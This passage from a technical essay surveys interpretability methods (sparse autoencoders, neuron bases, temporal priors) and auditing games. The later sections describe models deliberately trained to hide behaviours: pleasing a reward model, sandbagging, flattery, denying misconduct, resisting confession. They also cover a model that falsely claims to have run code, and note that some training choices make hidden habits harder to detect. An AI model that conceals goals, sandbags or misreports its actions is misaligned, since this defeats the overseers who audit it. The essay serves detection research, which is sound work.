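| JumpReLU | also set scores below a learned threshold to zero (here 0.8) | (3, 1, 0, 0) |
| TopK | keep only the *k* largest scores (here *k* = 1) | (3, 0, 0, 0) |

JumpReLU autoencoders usually penalize the number of active entries instead of the sum of their values. TopK autoencoders need no such penalty because *k* already limits that number.

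In the toy case, an SAE can find the unexpected feature x₄ without any labels. Suppose its dictionary has two entries for each coordinate, one for each sign, because the amount of an entry can't be negative. Suppose also that a TopK encoder keeps three entries per input. On 99% of inputs, x₄ is zero and three entries rebuild the activation exactly. On the rest, the encoder leaves out whichever of the four coordinates is smallest in magnitude, which is almost never x₄. The average squared error is about 0.003, compared with 0.25 for principal component analysis with three components.

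The same SAE may fail to separate the other three coordinates. On those 99 inputs, any three perpendicular axes in the space of x₁, x₂ and x₃ would also reconstruct the activation exactly, so training barely favors the axes that separate the topic from the declared concept. A supervised method, by contrast, finds the declared concept but misses x₄.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are good for discovering unknown concepts but less good for acting on known ones. They sort tasks by whether the concept is an input, as in "Does this text mention dogs?", or an output, as in "What concepts predict engagement with news headlines?"

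SAEs have done poorly on tasks of the first kind. Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 yes/no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They trained one logistic regression on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open language model, and another on the latents of an SAE. According to Peng and colleagues, the SAE added no predictive power, even when examples were scarce, labels were noisy or one answer was much more common than the other.

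AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tests how well methods can tell whether artificial texts contain each of 500 concepts. Four simple methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model, did this better than an SAE. AxBench also tests steering, which means changing activations so that a model's answer includes a chosen concept. For example, the model might have to mention the Golden Gate Bridge when asked "where should I visit today?" Raising the SAE latent that best predicted the concept worked less well than putting the request in the prompt or retraining the model on suitable answers.

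The detection results are partly unsurprising, because the encoder computes the latents from the activation. The latents can't contain more information about a concept than the activation does, and imperfect reconstruction suggests that they contain less. A probe on the full activation therefore has an advantage if somebody has already supplied the labels.

The evidence for discovery comes from different tasks. To find hypotheses about text, Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent whole texts), selected the latents that predicted a target such as engagement, and had a language model describe what those latents responded to. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models, and human raters found them more helpful. The same five researchers wrote this study and the position paper, so this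 study is not an independent test of the method.

Lindsey and colleagues used a close relative of the SAE to study how a model writes rhymes. The model wrote a line ending in "grab it", followed by one ending in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active at the end of the first line. This suggested that the model had planned the second line before starting it, and experiments that changed the activations confirmed this.

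In 2025, OpenAI researchers studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad answers begins to misbehave on unrelated subjects. They compared SAE latents in GPT-4o before and after such training and found one that responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Changing its strength could increase or suppress the misbehaviour. The researchers already knew that the model misbehaved, but they had not specified this "toxic persona" as the cause in advance.

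Movva and colleagues also used a target, engagement, but only after the SAE had learned its latents. Latents unrelated to engagement could still be examined later, whereas supervised PCA would have deleted the underlying variables before looking for components. If a latent suggests that headlines about protests attract readers, a researcher can easily check this by measuring how readers respond to new headlines about protests. Peng and colleagues argue that an unreliable latent therefore does less harm as a source of hypotheses than as a detector. But such a check can only reject a bad candidate, not reveal a concept missing from the SAE's dictionary.

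The position has softened a little since 2025. The 2026 ICML version is titled *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, which drops the original title's advice not to use SAEs to act on known concepts.

### The argument over the negative results

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made SAEs a lower priority in 2025. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025) describes an experiment that contributed to the decision. The researchers trained probes on 4,046 examples to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on 3,850 examples from other data sets. These included new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals.

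Probes limited to a few SAE latents were nearly perfect on familiar examples but worse on unfamiliar ones, while an ordinary probe on the whole activation was nearly perfect on both. The team had expected the limited probes to do better on unfamiliar examples because they would ignore accidental cues in the training data. Training the SAE further on real chats reduced the gap but did not close it.

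However, the SAE helped the researchers clean the ordinary probe's training data. Among the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests, they found one for question marks, because the harmless data included questions while the harmful data contained only instructions. They removed this and similar cues before training the probes, and doubted they would have noticed the problem from linear probes alone. But Kantamneni and colleagues had found such cues without an SAE, by reading the texts that scored highest on a linear probe.

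Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that the experiment really tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few understandable concepts, so even an SAE that broke activations into human concepts with nothing missing might not produce better probes. A member of the DeepMind team replied that such a large gap still suggested that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, and that the team had also based its decision on several other failures. The few successes had seemed narrow or "just in the domain of discovery".

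Another commenter raised a problem that matters more for unexpected features. The model may have its own concept of harmful intent, which matches the human one in most cases but not all. An SAE that found the model's concept would score lower on a benchmark labelled by people, even though its latent might predict the model's behaviour better. An analyst trying to find out what the model represents would want to discover the difference between the two concepts, but the benchmark counts it as an error because the labels set in advance which concept is correct.

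A good SAE could score badly for this reason, but that doesn't show that existing SAEs are good. One participant in the exchange thought SAEs resembled clustering methods and were unlikely to discover the "true" directions in a model. It was also unclear to this participant whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that don't need access to a model's activations. Participants also disagreed about how much discovery matters. One attributed only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding problems nobody had anticipated.

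### Shapes that an encoder can separate

Locatello and colleagues had already proved that no unsupervised method can identify the factors behind its data without assumptions. Hindupur and colleagues worked out what some of those assumptions are for SAEs. They showed that the encoder's rule can usually be written as a projection, which replaces the scores *v* with the nearest list in some permitted set *S*:

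*g*(*v*) = the *π* in *S* that minimises ‖*π* − *v*‖².

For ReLU, *S* contains every list without negative numbers. In the earlier example, (3, 1, 0, 0.5) is the closest such list to (3, 1, −2, 0.5). For TopK, the lists in *S* must also have at most *k* non-zero numbers. JumpReLU combines the ReLU projection with a second projection that determines which entries are on.

The permitted set determines which activations can switch an entry on, and hence which concepts can have an entry to themselves.

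| Encoder | Activations that switch on an entry | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | everything on one side of a flat boundary | those that a flat boundary separates from all others |
| TopK | wedges that spread out from a central point | those that differ in angle and all need the same number of directions |
| SpaDE | an area around a learned point | those that lie at a distance from one another |

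Suppose the activations for three concepts form clusters A, B and C in a row. Any flat boundary with B on its active side also has A or C on that side, so a ReLU entry that responds to B must also respond to another concept. Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE so that an entry can respond to B alone. Its encoder measures the squared distance from the activation to each of a set of learned points, then projects the results onto the set of lists of non-negative numbers that add up to one.

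The first test of the encoders used artificial clusters in two dimensions. It measured F1, which combines the share of an entry's activations that are correct with the share of a concept's examples that activate it. A perfect score is 1. ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on a concept that a flat boundary could separate from the others, but never above 0.5 on one that it couldn't. TopK did rather poorly on both concepts, and SpaDE scored 1 on both.

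A second experiment used clusters that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 or 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when *k* was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. An analyst who sets *k* to 20 therefore assumes, perhaps unknowingly, that no concept needs many more than 20 directions. The other encoders could use more entries for clusters with more dimensions.

The researchers also looked at real networks. In a small transformer they trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE had entries that matched parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. In DINOv2, an image model, SpaDE had the most specific entries for all ten classes of photograph, with perfect scores for a few, including French horns and petrol pumps.

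In *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show that changing the encoder can reveal concepts that another encoder missed, but they could measure this only because they knew the clusters, grammar and photograph classes in advance. The concepts they studied were mutually exclusive, and they didn't test a large language model. They don't claim that SpaDE is the best encoder, and they warn that it can split one concept into several special cases. They also say that comparing SAEs by reconstruction error and number of active entries, the usual method, isn't enough to judge how well they find concepts.

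Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, studied SAEs that use the same unit-length directions for encoding and decoding. If the encoder has no added constants, training pushes the directions of latents that are active together towards right angles. Adding constants, or using different directions for encoding and decoding, allows these latents' directions to overlap. So two latents at right angles may seem to represent unrelated concepts partly because of the encoder's design.

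An analyst can also abandon single directions. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided the activation space into as many as 32,000 regions and described each activation by its region and its position there:

*a* = *μ*ₖ + *W*ₖ*z*ₖ + noise,

where *μ*ₖ is the centre of region *k* and the columns of *W*ₖ are ten directions along which activations vary near it. In most settings, this worked better than SAEs for steering Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Several neighbouring regions could together cover a broad concept such as emotion, which no single direction would capture. But the researchers had to choose the number of regions, and they gave every region ten directions partly to keep training manageable. The axes inside a region aren't unique either, because rotating them gives an equally good fit.

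### Assumptions about time

SAEs also have an implicit prior about time. Lubana and colleagues showed that SAEs treat what a model represents at one token as independent of what it represents at the next, although a text's subject usually lasts for many tokens. If tokens were independent and a topic were active on 1% of them, the probability that it would be active on ten particular tokens in a row would be 10⁻²⁰. In a real article, a topic could easily stay active for hundreds of tokens.

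The same prior implies that the number of active concepts follows the same distribution at every token. But Lubana and colleagues found that activations became more complex as a passage went on, presumably because the model had more context to keep track of. They proved that if activations can vary in at least as many independent ways as the SAE has entries to use, the SAE must represent some nearly identical activations with different sets of entries. An analyst may then see several features where the model has one that changes gradually.

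Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each activation into a part that earlier tokens predict and a part that is new:

*a*ₜ = *a*(predictable)ₜ + *a*(new)ₜ.

An attention step estimates the predictable part of each activation from a weighted combination of earlier activations, and an ordinary SAE handles the rest. On web text, the method rebuilt Gemma 2 2B's activations as accurately as the best standard SAE. It also recovered structure that the standard SAEs missed. In "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb meaning to operate, but readers first take it for a noun. Similarities in the predictable part matched the correct reading, while those in the SAE latents matched the mistaken one. In 50 artificial stories, the predictable part was also much more similar between tokens from the same event than between tokens from different events.

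Lubana and colleagues point out that their method still has a prior. It assumes that the new parts of different tokens are independent, which is more plausible than the assumption it replaces.

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) builds in an assumption from linguistics that meaning changes slowly over a text while grammar changes from word to word. The method reserves 20% of the dictionary for high-level features, without specifying which subjects they should represent. An added loss term encourages these features to activate at similar strengths on neighbouring tokens and at different strengths in unrelated passages. The other 80% of the dictionary reconstructs what the high-level features don't capture.

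With this change, probes on the latents were much better than probes on other SAEs at identifying the subject of a question and the passage a token came from, and about as good at identifying parts of speech. When the researchers joined a passage from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and a passage from the Bhagavad Gita, the high-level features changed smoothly at the joins, while features from a standard SAE changed at almost every token.

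This declared prior concerns the form of features instead of their content, so it doesn't restrict the analyst to named concepts. But it could affect where a feature for deception ends up. If a model represents its decision to deceive only at the token where a false statement begins, the feature doesn't fit the slow part of the dictionary. It would probably go into the other part with punctuation and grammar, where an analyst interested in meaning might not look.

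### Reading the network's own neurons

Some researchers now propose to skip the learned dictionary and interpret the network's neurons directly. In a language model, a neuron is usually a unit in a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. It computes one number and adds a fixed direction, scaled by that number, to the activation. The neurons therefore form a dictionary that the network already has from training.

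Interpretability researchers had largely given up on neurons as a dictionary. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons were a poor unit for human understanding because many responded to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers usually explained such mixtures by superposition and proposed SAEs as the remedy.

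Several studies in 2026 challenged this view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons were as sparse a set of features as SAE latents. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata, who helped to find the circuit with the car feature, now thinks researchers misread it. He thinks most neurons that seem to mix concepts developed by extending an existing concept. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself".

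In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the activation. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Neurons also have a mathematical advantage over learned directions. Even when activations alone can't show which axes are right, the network's calculation can, because it applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately. ReLU, for instance, turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we rotated the axes by 45 degrees, applied ReLU and rotated back, we would get either (1, −1) or (0, 0), depending on the direction of rotation. The choice of axes therefore changes the calculation, and an analyst who uses the neuron axes doesn't have to choose a dictionary size, a penalty or an encoder.

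However, axes that matter to the network may still be hard for people to interpret. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components explained AlexNet, an early image classifier, more completely and more understandably than its neurons did. This finding may not apply to newer designs. Cammarata reports that the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer of another image model rose from almost none to at least 99% with ordinary improvements to the architecture.

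Another difficulty is that analysts have more neurons to interpret as models grow. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step in the main part of a Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest did (21.5% against 37.9%), but about twenty times as many neurons for each token.

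An average loss, like total variance, can hide a rare feature. If removing the weak activations raised the loss by 5 on one token in 10,000, the average would rise by only 0.0005. A neuron's main role can also hide a rare one. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that occasionally has a separate role involving tornadoes. Labelling it "Colorado" would merge the two. Features can also be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although the neurons generally represented related concepts. A feature for journalists in the email model might likewise be divided among neurons with accurate names such as "newspapers" and "questions".

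### Names and the return of expectations

If the directions are the network's own neurons, the analyst doesn't choose them, but someone still has to decide what each one means. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" when a text concerns either John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, or the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap point out that its automated description, which is based on when it is active, doesn't mention John. The neuron appears to represent two unrelated concepts if an analyst reads only its inputs, but to have a single function if they read its outputs. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that the count of single-purpose neurons depends on what counts as one concept, as does Cammarata, who adds that it also depends on how weak an activation the analyst examines.

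Choosing neurons for a practical purpose again requires declaring a concept first. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text without training a classifier. The neurons usually did better than keyword search and worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. But an AI agent or a similarity search first had to pick neurons that matched the kind of harm in question.

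SAE latents also need names. Researchers usually give a language model some texts on which a latent is strongly active and some on which it isn't, and ask what distinguishes them. Peng and colleagues say that researchers haven't agreed on how to select these texts. A vague description may be enough to separate the strongest examples from random ones, and a very specific one may fit only the strongest. The descriptions are also limited to what the language model can put into words. When Shafran and colleagues examined active SAE features in context, they couldn't directly interpret 75% of them on average.

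A convincing description of a feature doesn't prove that training put the feature there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that SAEs can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A feature's description therefore needs a comparison with an untrained network, just as a probe's accuracy does.

Expectations about names can even change the dictionary. The DeepMind team noticed that some SAE latents were active on more than 10% of tokens and often seemed impossible to interpret. To discourage them, the researchers changed the penalty to

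λ[*ω*₁(1 + *ω*₁/*ω*₀) + … + *ω*_M(1 + *ω*_M/*ω*₀)],

where *ω*ᵢ is the share of tokens on which latent *i* is active and *ω*₀ sets what counts as frequent. With *ω*₀ = 0.01, a latent active on 0.1% of tokens costs only 1.1 times as much as it would without the added term, but one active on 10% costs 11 times as much. This removed most of the frequent latents with a small increase in reconstruction error, and the average score for interpretability stayed the same or improved.

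A commenter on the team's report objected that the frequent latents might be parts of real features that need several directions at once. If so, the new penalty would break those features into pieces that are easier to name but further from what the model represents. The team called this "pretty plausible" and said it was offering the penalty as an idea to build on, not as a better way to train SAEs.

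## Audits of models with planted hidden behaviour

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a concealed behaviour, and investigators try to find it without knowing what it is. The benchmarks on which SAEs did poorly were different because they gave each tool a concept to detect. In the email example, the first team might train the model to delay every message from a journalist and to deny doing so. The investigators would get the model, some tools and a deadline.

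Auditing a model with planted hidden behaviour tests discovery more directly than a probing benchmark, where analysts have already chosen and labelled the concept. The team that planted the behaviour knows the answer, so it can also tell when the investigators have missed it.

### Games with human teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to please its reward model, an automated grader used in training, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams auditing the model found the objective. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), teams did so by inspecting active features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The SAE was not set up to look for reward models, so this is some evidence that a tool that doesn't rely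 on a list of directions chosen in advance can help people find an objective they did not expect. But SAEs were only one of several techniques used in the audit, and four teams studying one model are too few to separate the value of a tool from the skill of its users.

Knowing the concept in advance does not guarantee success. In the game that Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the investigators knew they were looking for sandbagging, but they misjudged most of the five models they examined. The team that built the models had given some of them distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. Deception probes correctly flagged a sandbagging model, but they also flagged harmless models because of these habits. The investigators therefore could not tell whether the probes were responding to sandbagging.

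Training a model on a single correct answer to a test question worked better, restoring full performance in every sandbagging model. But it sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

### AuditBench

Human investigators can't repeat an audit once they know the hidden behaviour, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent. They built 56 models for it to study, all from Llama 3.3 70B, by combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training the models not to confess. The behaviours included flattering every user and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in some models by training on example conversations, and in others by training on 40,000 invented documents that described it. The stronger training against confession also penalised examples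 of confession.

The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool. The tools differ in how much someone had to supply beforehand.

| Tool | What somebody had to supply | Success |
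|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | questions that might bring out the behaviour | 35.5% |
| Prefilling | the first words of the model's answer | about 35% |
| Text completion | the start of a document | about 35% |
| User sampling, where the model writes the user's message | nothing, or a scene to set | about 35% |
| Prefilling in bulk | an optional hint | 51.6% |
| Text completion in bulk | an optional hint | 58.0% |
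| User sampling in bulk | an optional hint | 53.2% |
| Petri, an automated tester | 106 scenarios, largely about high-stakes sabotage | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | an honest and a dishonest answer | 22.3% |
| Confession steering | answer openings that invite a confession | beat chat on 8 of 14 behaviours |
| Activation oracle | 50 prompts and one general question | beat chat on 8 of 14 behaviours |
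| Sparse autoencoder | 50 prompts and rules for selecting features | little benefit |
| Logit lens | 50 prompts | little benefit |

In the bulk versions, another language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time. The two steering tools added a direction to the activations and showed the agent the changed answer beside the normal one. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

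The three best tools were black-box, meaning they use only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box tools, which read or change activations, helped mainly on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. On those models, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered average success by about 3.5 percentage points. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

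In one case, user sampling, a black-box tool, supplied a concept that the investigator lacked. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, and no white-box tool helped. But when a model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This prompted the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies. With the bulk version of user sampling, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The invented users probably reflected the models' training data, so the tool may work less well on behaviour that did not come from such concentrated training.

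### Choices inside the SAE tool

The SAE tool in AuditBench reflected many of the researchers' expectations, even though an SAE learns its dictionary without labels. The researchers used a dictionary made for the original Llama model, so it may have lacked entries for whatever the extra training introduced. They recorded activations on 50 fixed prompts, many of them about secrets, such as "What are you optimizing for that users don't know about?" A language model then removed features for grammar, formatting and generic AI behaviour, and rejected groups of features about a model's identity or communication style.

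These rules could hide some of the planted behaviours, because two of the 14, constant flattery and growing enthusiasm over a conversation, are styles of communication. The researchers had good reason to filter, since the raw output was too long and noisy for the agent to use. But the filter is an explicit prior about which features matter, applied to the output of an unsupervised method.

The SAE tool's best reported result was on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 when it also had the SAE, whose features related to AI governance led it to ask about policy. This result needs caution because the model was one of 12 that the researchers had set aside for developing their tools and used to choose the filter's threshold. On the same model, the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with the activation oracle and in 15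 with each of two bulk tools.

### From evidence to the right guess

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored each tool's output without having an agent investigate the model. In one test, a judge that knew the planted behaviour decided whether the output would help someone find it. Tools that did well on such tests did not always help the agent, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

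Part of the gap came from how the agent used its tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Other tools distracted it from better ideas. Honesty steering often made models report faults they did not have, and the agent then investigated those faults.

The agent also failed to turn good evidence into the right hypothesis. One planted behaviour was to write programs that contain the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. The SAE showed the agent a separate, accurately described feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not think of the planted behaviour.

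Black-box evidence could fail in the same way. Petri's summaries clearly and correctly described one model's growing enthusiasm, but the agent took it for sycophancy, merging an unfamiliar behaviour into a familiar category.

### Traces of narrow training

A planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 models with the versions that existed before the behaviour was planted. They ran both versions on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text and calculated the average difference

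*δ* = average of (*a*_after − *a*_before)

at each of the first five tokens. They then translated *δ* into words, or added it to the activations while the model answered an unrelated request. When they did this to a model trained to love cats, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist produced "cozy cat coffee".

An agent with these results identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without them did so for 39%, although it could send ten times as many prompts. The method requires the earlier model but no list of concepts, and it assumes that the important change shows up in the average.

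This assumption suits narrow training, where every example concerns the same subject. A model can reduce its errors on such data by representing the subject all the time, even when the input is about something else. When Minder and colleagues removed the *δ* direction, their test models got worse at predicting the training data, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text.

As with the Jacobian lens, averaging could hide a rarer change. In the toy case, if training added 5 to x₄ on only one input in 200, the average difference along x₄ would be 0.025. In real models, Minder and colleagues found that broad training of the kind used for chat assistants left few or no traces.

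Mixing unrelated text into the training data could weaken the traces, though it sometimes made the model learn the planted behaviour less well. Szablewski and colleagues tested this on small models with three harmless behaviours, such as mentioning submarines in any military discussion. They trained the models in seven ways and adjusted the training so that each version showed its behaviour about equally often. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing in unrelated data made the behaviour harder to find in two, easier in two and about the same in four.

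Other changes had a more consistent effect. Szablewski and colleagues trained new models on the answers of models that already had a habit. The new models showed it about as often, but activation oracles' average success fell from 41.1% to 16.3%. Building the habit into part of a model's original training data also usually made it hard to find. Success in an auditing game therefore depends heavily on how the first team trained the model, even when the behaviour is equally common. The researchers also tried SAEs, but left them out of the main comparison because the SAEs gave little valid signal. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

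### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested interpretability tools on naturally occurring behaviour. They collected 30 answers to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had a language model flag anything unexpected. An agent then edited each prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers because the function's inputs had misleading names, "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers.

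To test the tools, the researchers showed a second agent the conversation and a proposed edit from these experiments, and asked it to predict whether the edit would substantially change the behaviour. The agent could consult an activation oracle, an SAE or a natural-language autoencoder. None of the tools improved its predictions. Across the settings tested on Gemma, they changed the AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004.

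The outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The natural-language descriptions included an explicit statement of cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviour is easier to detect because it introduces something foreign to the prompt. If "cat" appears in the activations for a question about physics, an investigator will notice. But the word "max" is already in the prompt, so finding it in the activations reveals little.

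This is strong evidence against relying on these tools to choose between explanations. It is weaker evidence about discovery, because the agent received a suspected cause and an observed behaviour, so someone could accept the result and still defend SAEs as a source of hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues reply that a language model can often guess the explanation without the tool. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause, described only the behaviour to two older models and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

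That reply is limited because the researchers wrote the descriptions after they knew the answers, and in every case somebody had already noticed the behaviour. The models may also have read about one of the causes, planning ahead in a rhyme, because Lindsey and colleagues had already described it. If a feature had not yet affected any visible answer, a language model would have nothing to guess from.

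### Testing a suspicion without knowing the trigger

An investigator may suspect a behaviour but not know when it appears. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, propose training the model on open examples of that behaviour while changing only a small, random share of its adjustable weights. A model that already has the behaviour should learn to show it more easily than one that does not. They measure this by

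*R* = score after training a share *p* of the weights / score after training all of them.

If *p* is too small, neither model learns the behaviour, and if it is too large, both do. Values of *p* between 3% and 25% usually worked.

Kane and colleagues planted five behaviours in models, such as leaving out obvious risks, that appeared only when the instructions implied that nobody would review the answer. Ten established methods for drawing out hidden behaviour failed to distinguish these models from clean ones. Training 5% of the weights did distinguish them, even though the training examples never included the trigger.

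The method also worked on behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code, though it never did so on the researchers' ordinary test prompts. With 5% of the weights, *R* was 0.64 for this behaviour and zero for lashing out at the user or recommending hard drugs. An extensive earlier search had found prompts that produced these false claims, but none that produced the other two behaviours.

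Limited-parameter fine-tuning still requires a declared concept, because somebody must write examples of the suspected behaviour. The examples do not have to match that behaviour exactly. For the AuditBench model that was sceptical of AI regulation, Kane and colleagues used answers that dismissed a company's internal safety checks. Training on related examples distinguished all seven AuditBench models they tested from the original model. The method can therefore detect behaviours related to the declared concept, but the researchers knew what was hidden when they chose the examples. An investigator without that knowledge would need a separate set of examples for every suspicion. The researchers have not measured how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour, and it does not identify what triggers the behaviour.

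### What the investigators already knew

Every model the AuditBench agent studied had a planted behaviour. The agent was told this, and was told to keep looking even if it felt certain. It had ten guesses, with no penalty for wrong ones. An auditor of a new model doesn't know whether anything is hidden and has to decide when to stop looking. The sandbagging game was more realistic in this respect because it included harmless models, and false alarms were one of the main reasons the investigators lost.

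AuditBench also gives no credit for discovering a fault that the researchers did not plant, such as one that Llama already had. A run succeeds only if a guess names the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found an unplanted fault themselves in a separate check, in which a language model read 11,060 records of investigations and looked for behaviour that they had not planted. Some models carried on after finishing an answer and wrote the user's next message. This happened in about a fifth of the records, almost always in models with the stronger training against confession. The cause was an error in the training data, where on average 11.2% of the examples had a user's message as the target. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. The check that found the fault used only text, with no access to activations, and was not looking for any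 specific fault.

None of these studies varies only the declared concept. In AuditBench, honesty steering and confession steering both start from a concept the researchers chose, yet honesty steering was the worst tool and confession steering was one of the two best white-box tools. The SAE and the activation oracle don't require a named concept, and their scores also differed widely. These tools extract different things from a model, so we can't tell from their scores whether declaring a concept helped or hurt. A direct test would give the same agent the same tool with a correct hint, a wrong hint or no hint, and include some models with nothing planted. The bulk tools in AuditBench already accept hints, so researchers could run this test with little extra tooling.

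## Using known concepts to search for unknown ones

A list of known concepts can also help an analyst find unknown ones. The analyst removes whatever the listed concepts explain from the activations and studies the rest, using the list to decide what to ignore instead of what to look for. In the email example, the analyst would subtract everything that tracks complaints and refund requests and check whether any pattern remains, but would still have to decide what counts as a pattern.

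### Expectations as a probability distribution

In *Informative Data Projections*, De Bie, Lijffijt and colleagues (2015) treat a view of the data as interesting if a particular person would have thought it improbable. Their method has three steps.

1. The analyst states some expectations as averages, such as the average squared length of the data points.
2. Many probability distributions have those averages. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, which is the most random of them and so adds the fewest further assumptions. This is the background distribution.
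3. For each direction *w*, the method calculates how improbable the actual positions along *w* are under the background distribution, and shows the analyst the direction with the highest

 surprise(*w*) = −log *P*(positions along *w*).

If the analyst states only the average squared length, the background distribution is a round normal cloud with some variance σ² in every direction. The surprise is then a constant plus

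(1/2σ²) × [(*w*·*x*₁)² + (*w*·*x*₂)² + …],

which is highest along the first principal component. PCA therefore suits someone who expects the data to vary equally in all directions. Nobody who has looked at the variances inside a language model would expect that.

The results depend on what the analyst expects. An analyst who expects outliers can instead state the average order of magnitude of the squared lengths, which gives a background distribution with heavier tails. De Bie and colleagues tested this on 10,000 artificial points, 2,000 of which had 100 times the variance of the others. Those 2,000 points almost entirely determined the directions PCA found, while the new method also showed how the other 8,000 were arranged. In the toy case, expecting outliers would make the unexpected feature x₄ harder to find, because rare, large values would no longer count as surprising.

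Puolamäki, Oikarinen and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Visual Data Exploration with Subjective Feedback*, made the method interactive. Their program shows the analyst a two-dimensional view, and the analyst marks any points that seem to form a cluster. The program adds the cluster's mean and variances to the expectations and recalculates the background distribution. It then rescales each point by its own expected mean *m*ᵢ and covariance Σᵢ:

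*y*ᵢ = Σᵢ^(−1/2)(*x*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ).

If the expectations explain the data, the rescaled points form a round, normally distributed cloud. If they don't, the next view shows where the points differ most from such a cloud.

The researchers tested the program on 1,335 British texts, describing each by its counts of 100 common words. The first cluster they marked matched the transcribed conversations almost exactly, although the program had no genre labels. The second combined academic prose with newspapers. After that, the program showed no striking difference between the data and the expectations, so the search ended without separating those two genres. An analyst who finds no more surprises may still be missing differences that the program doesn't measure.

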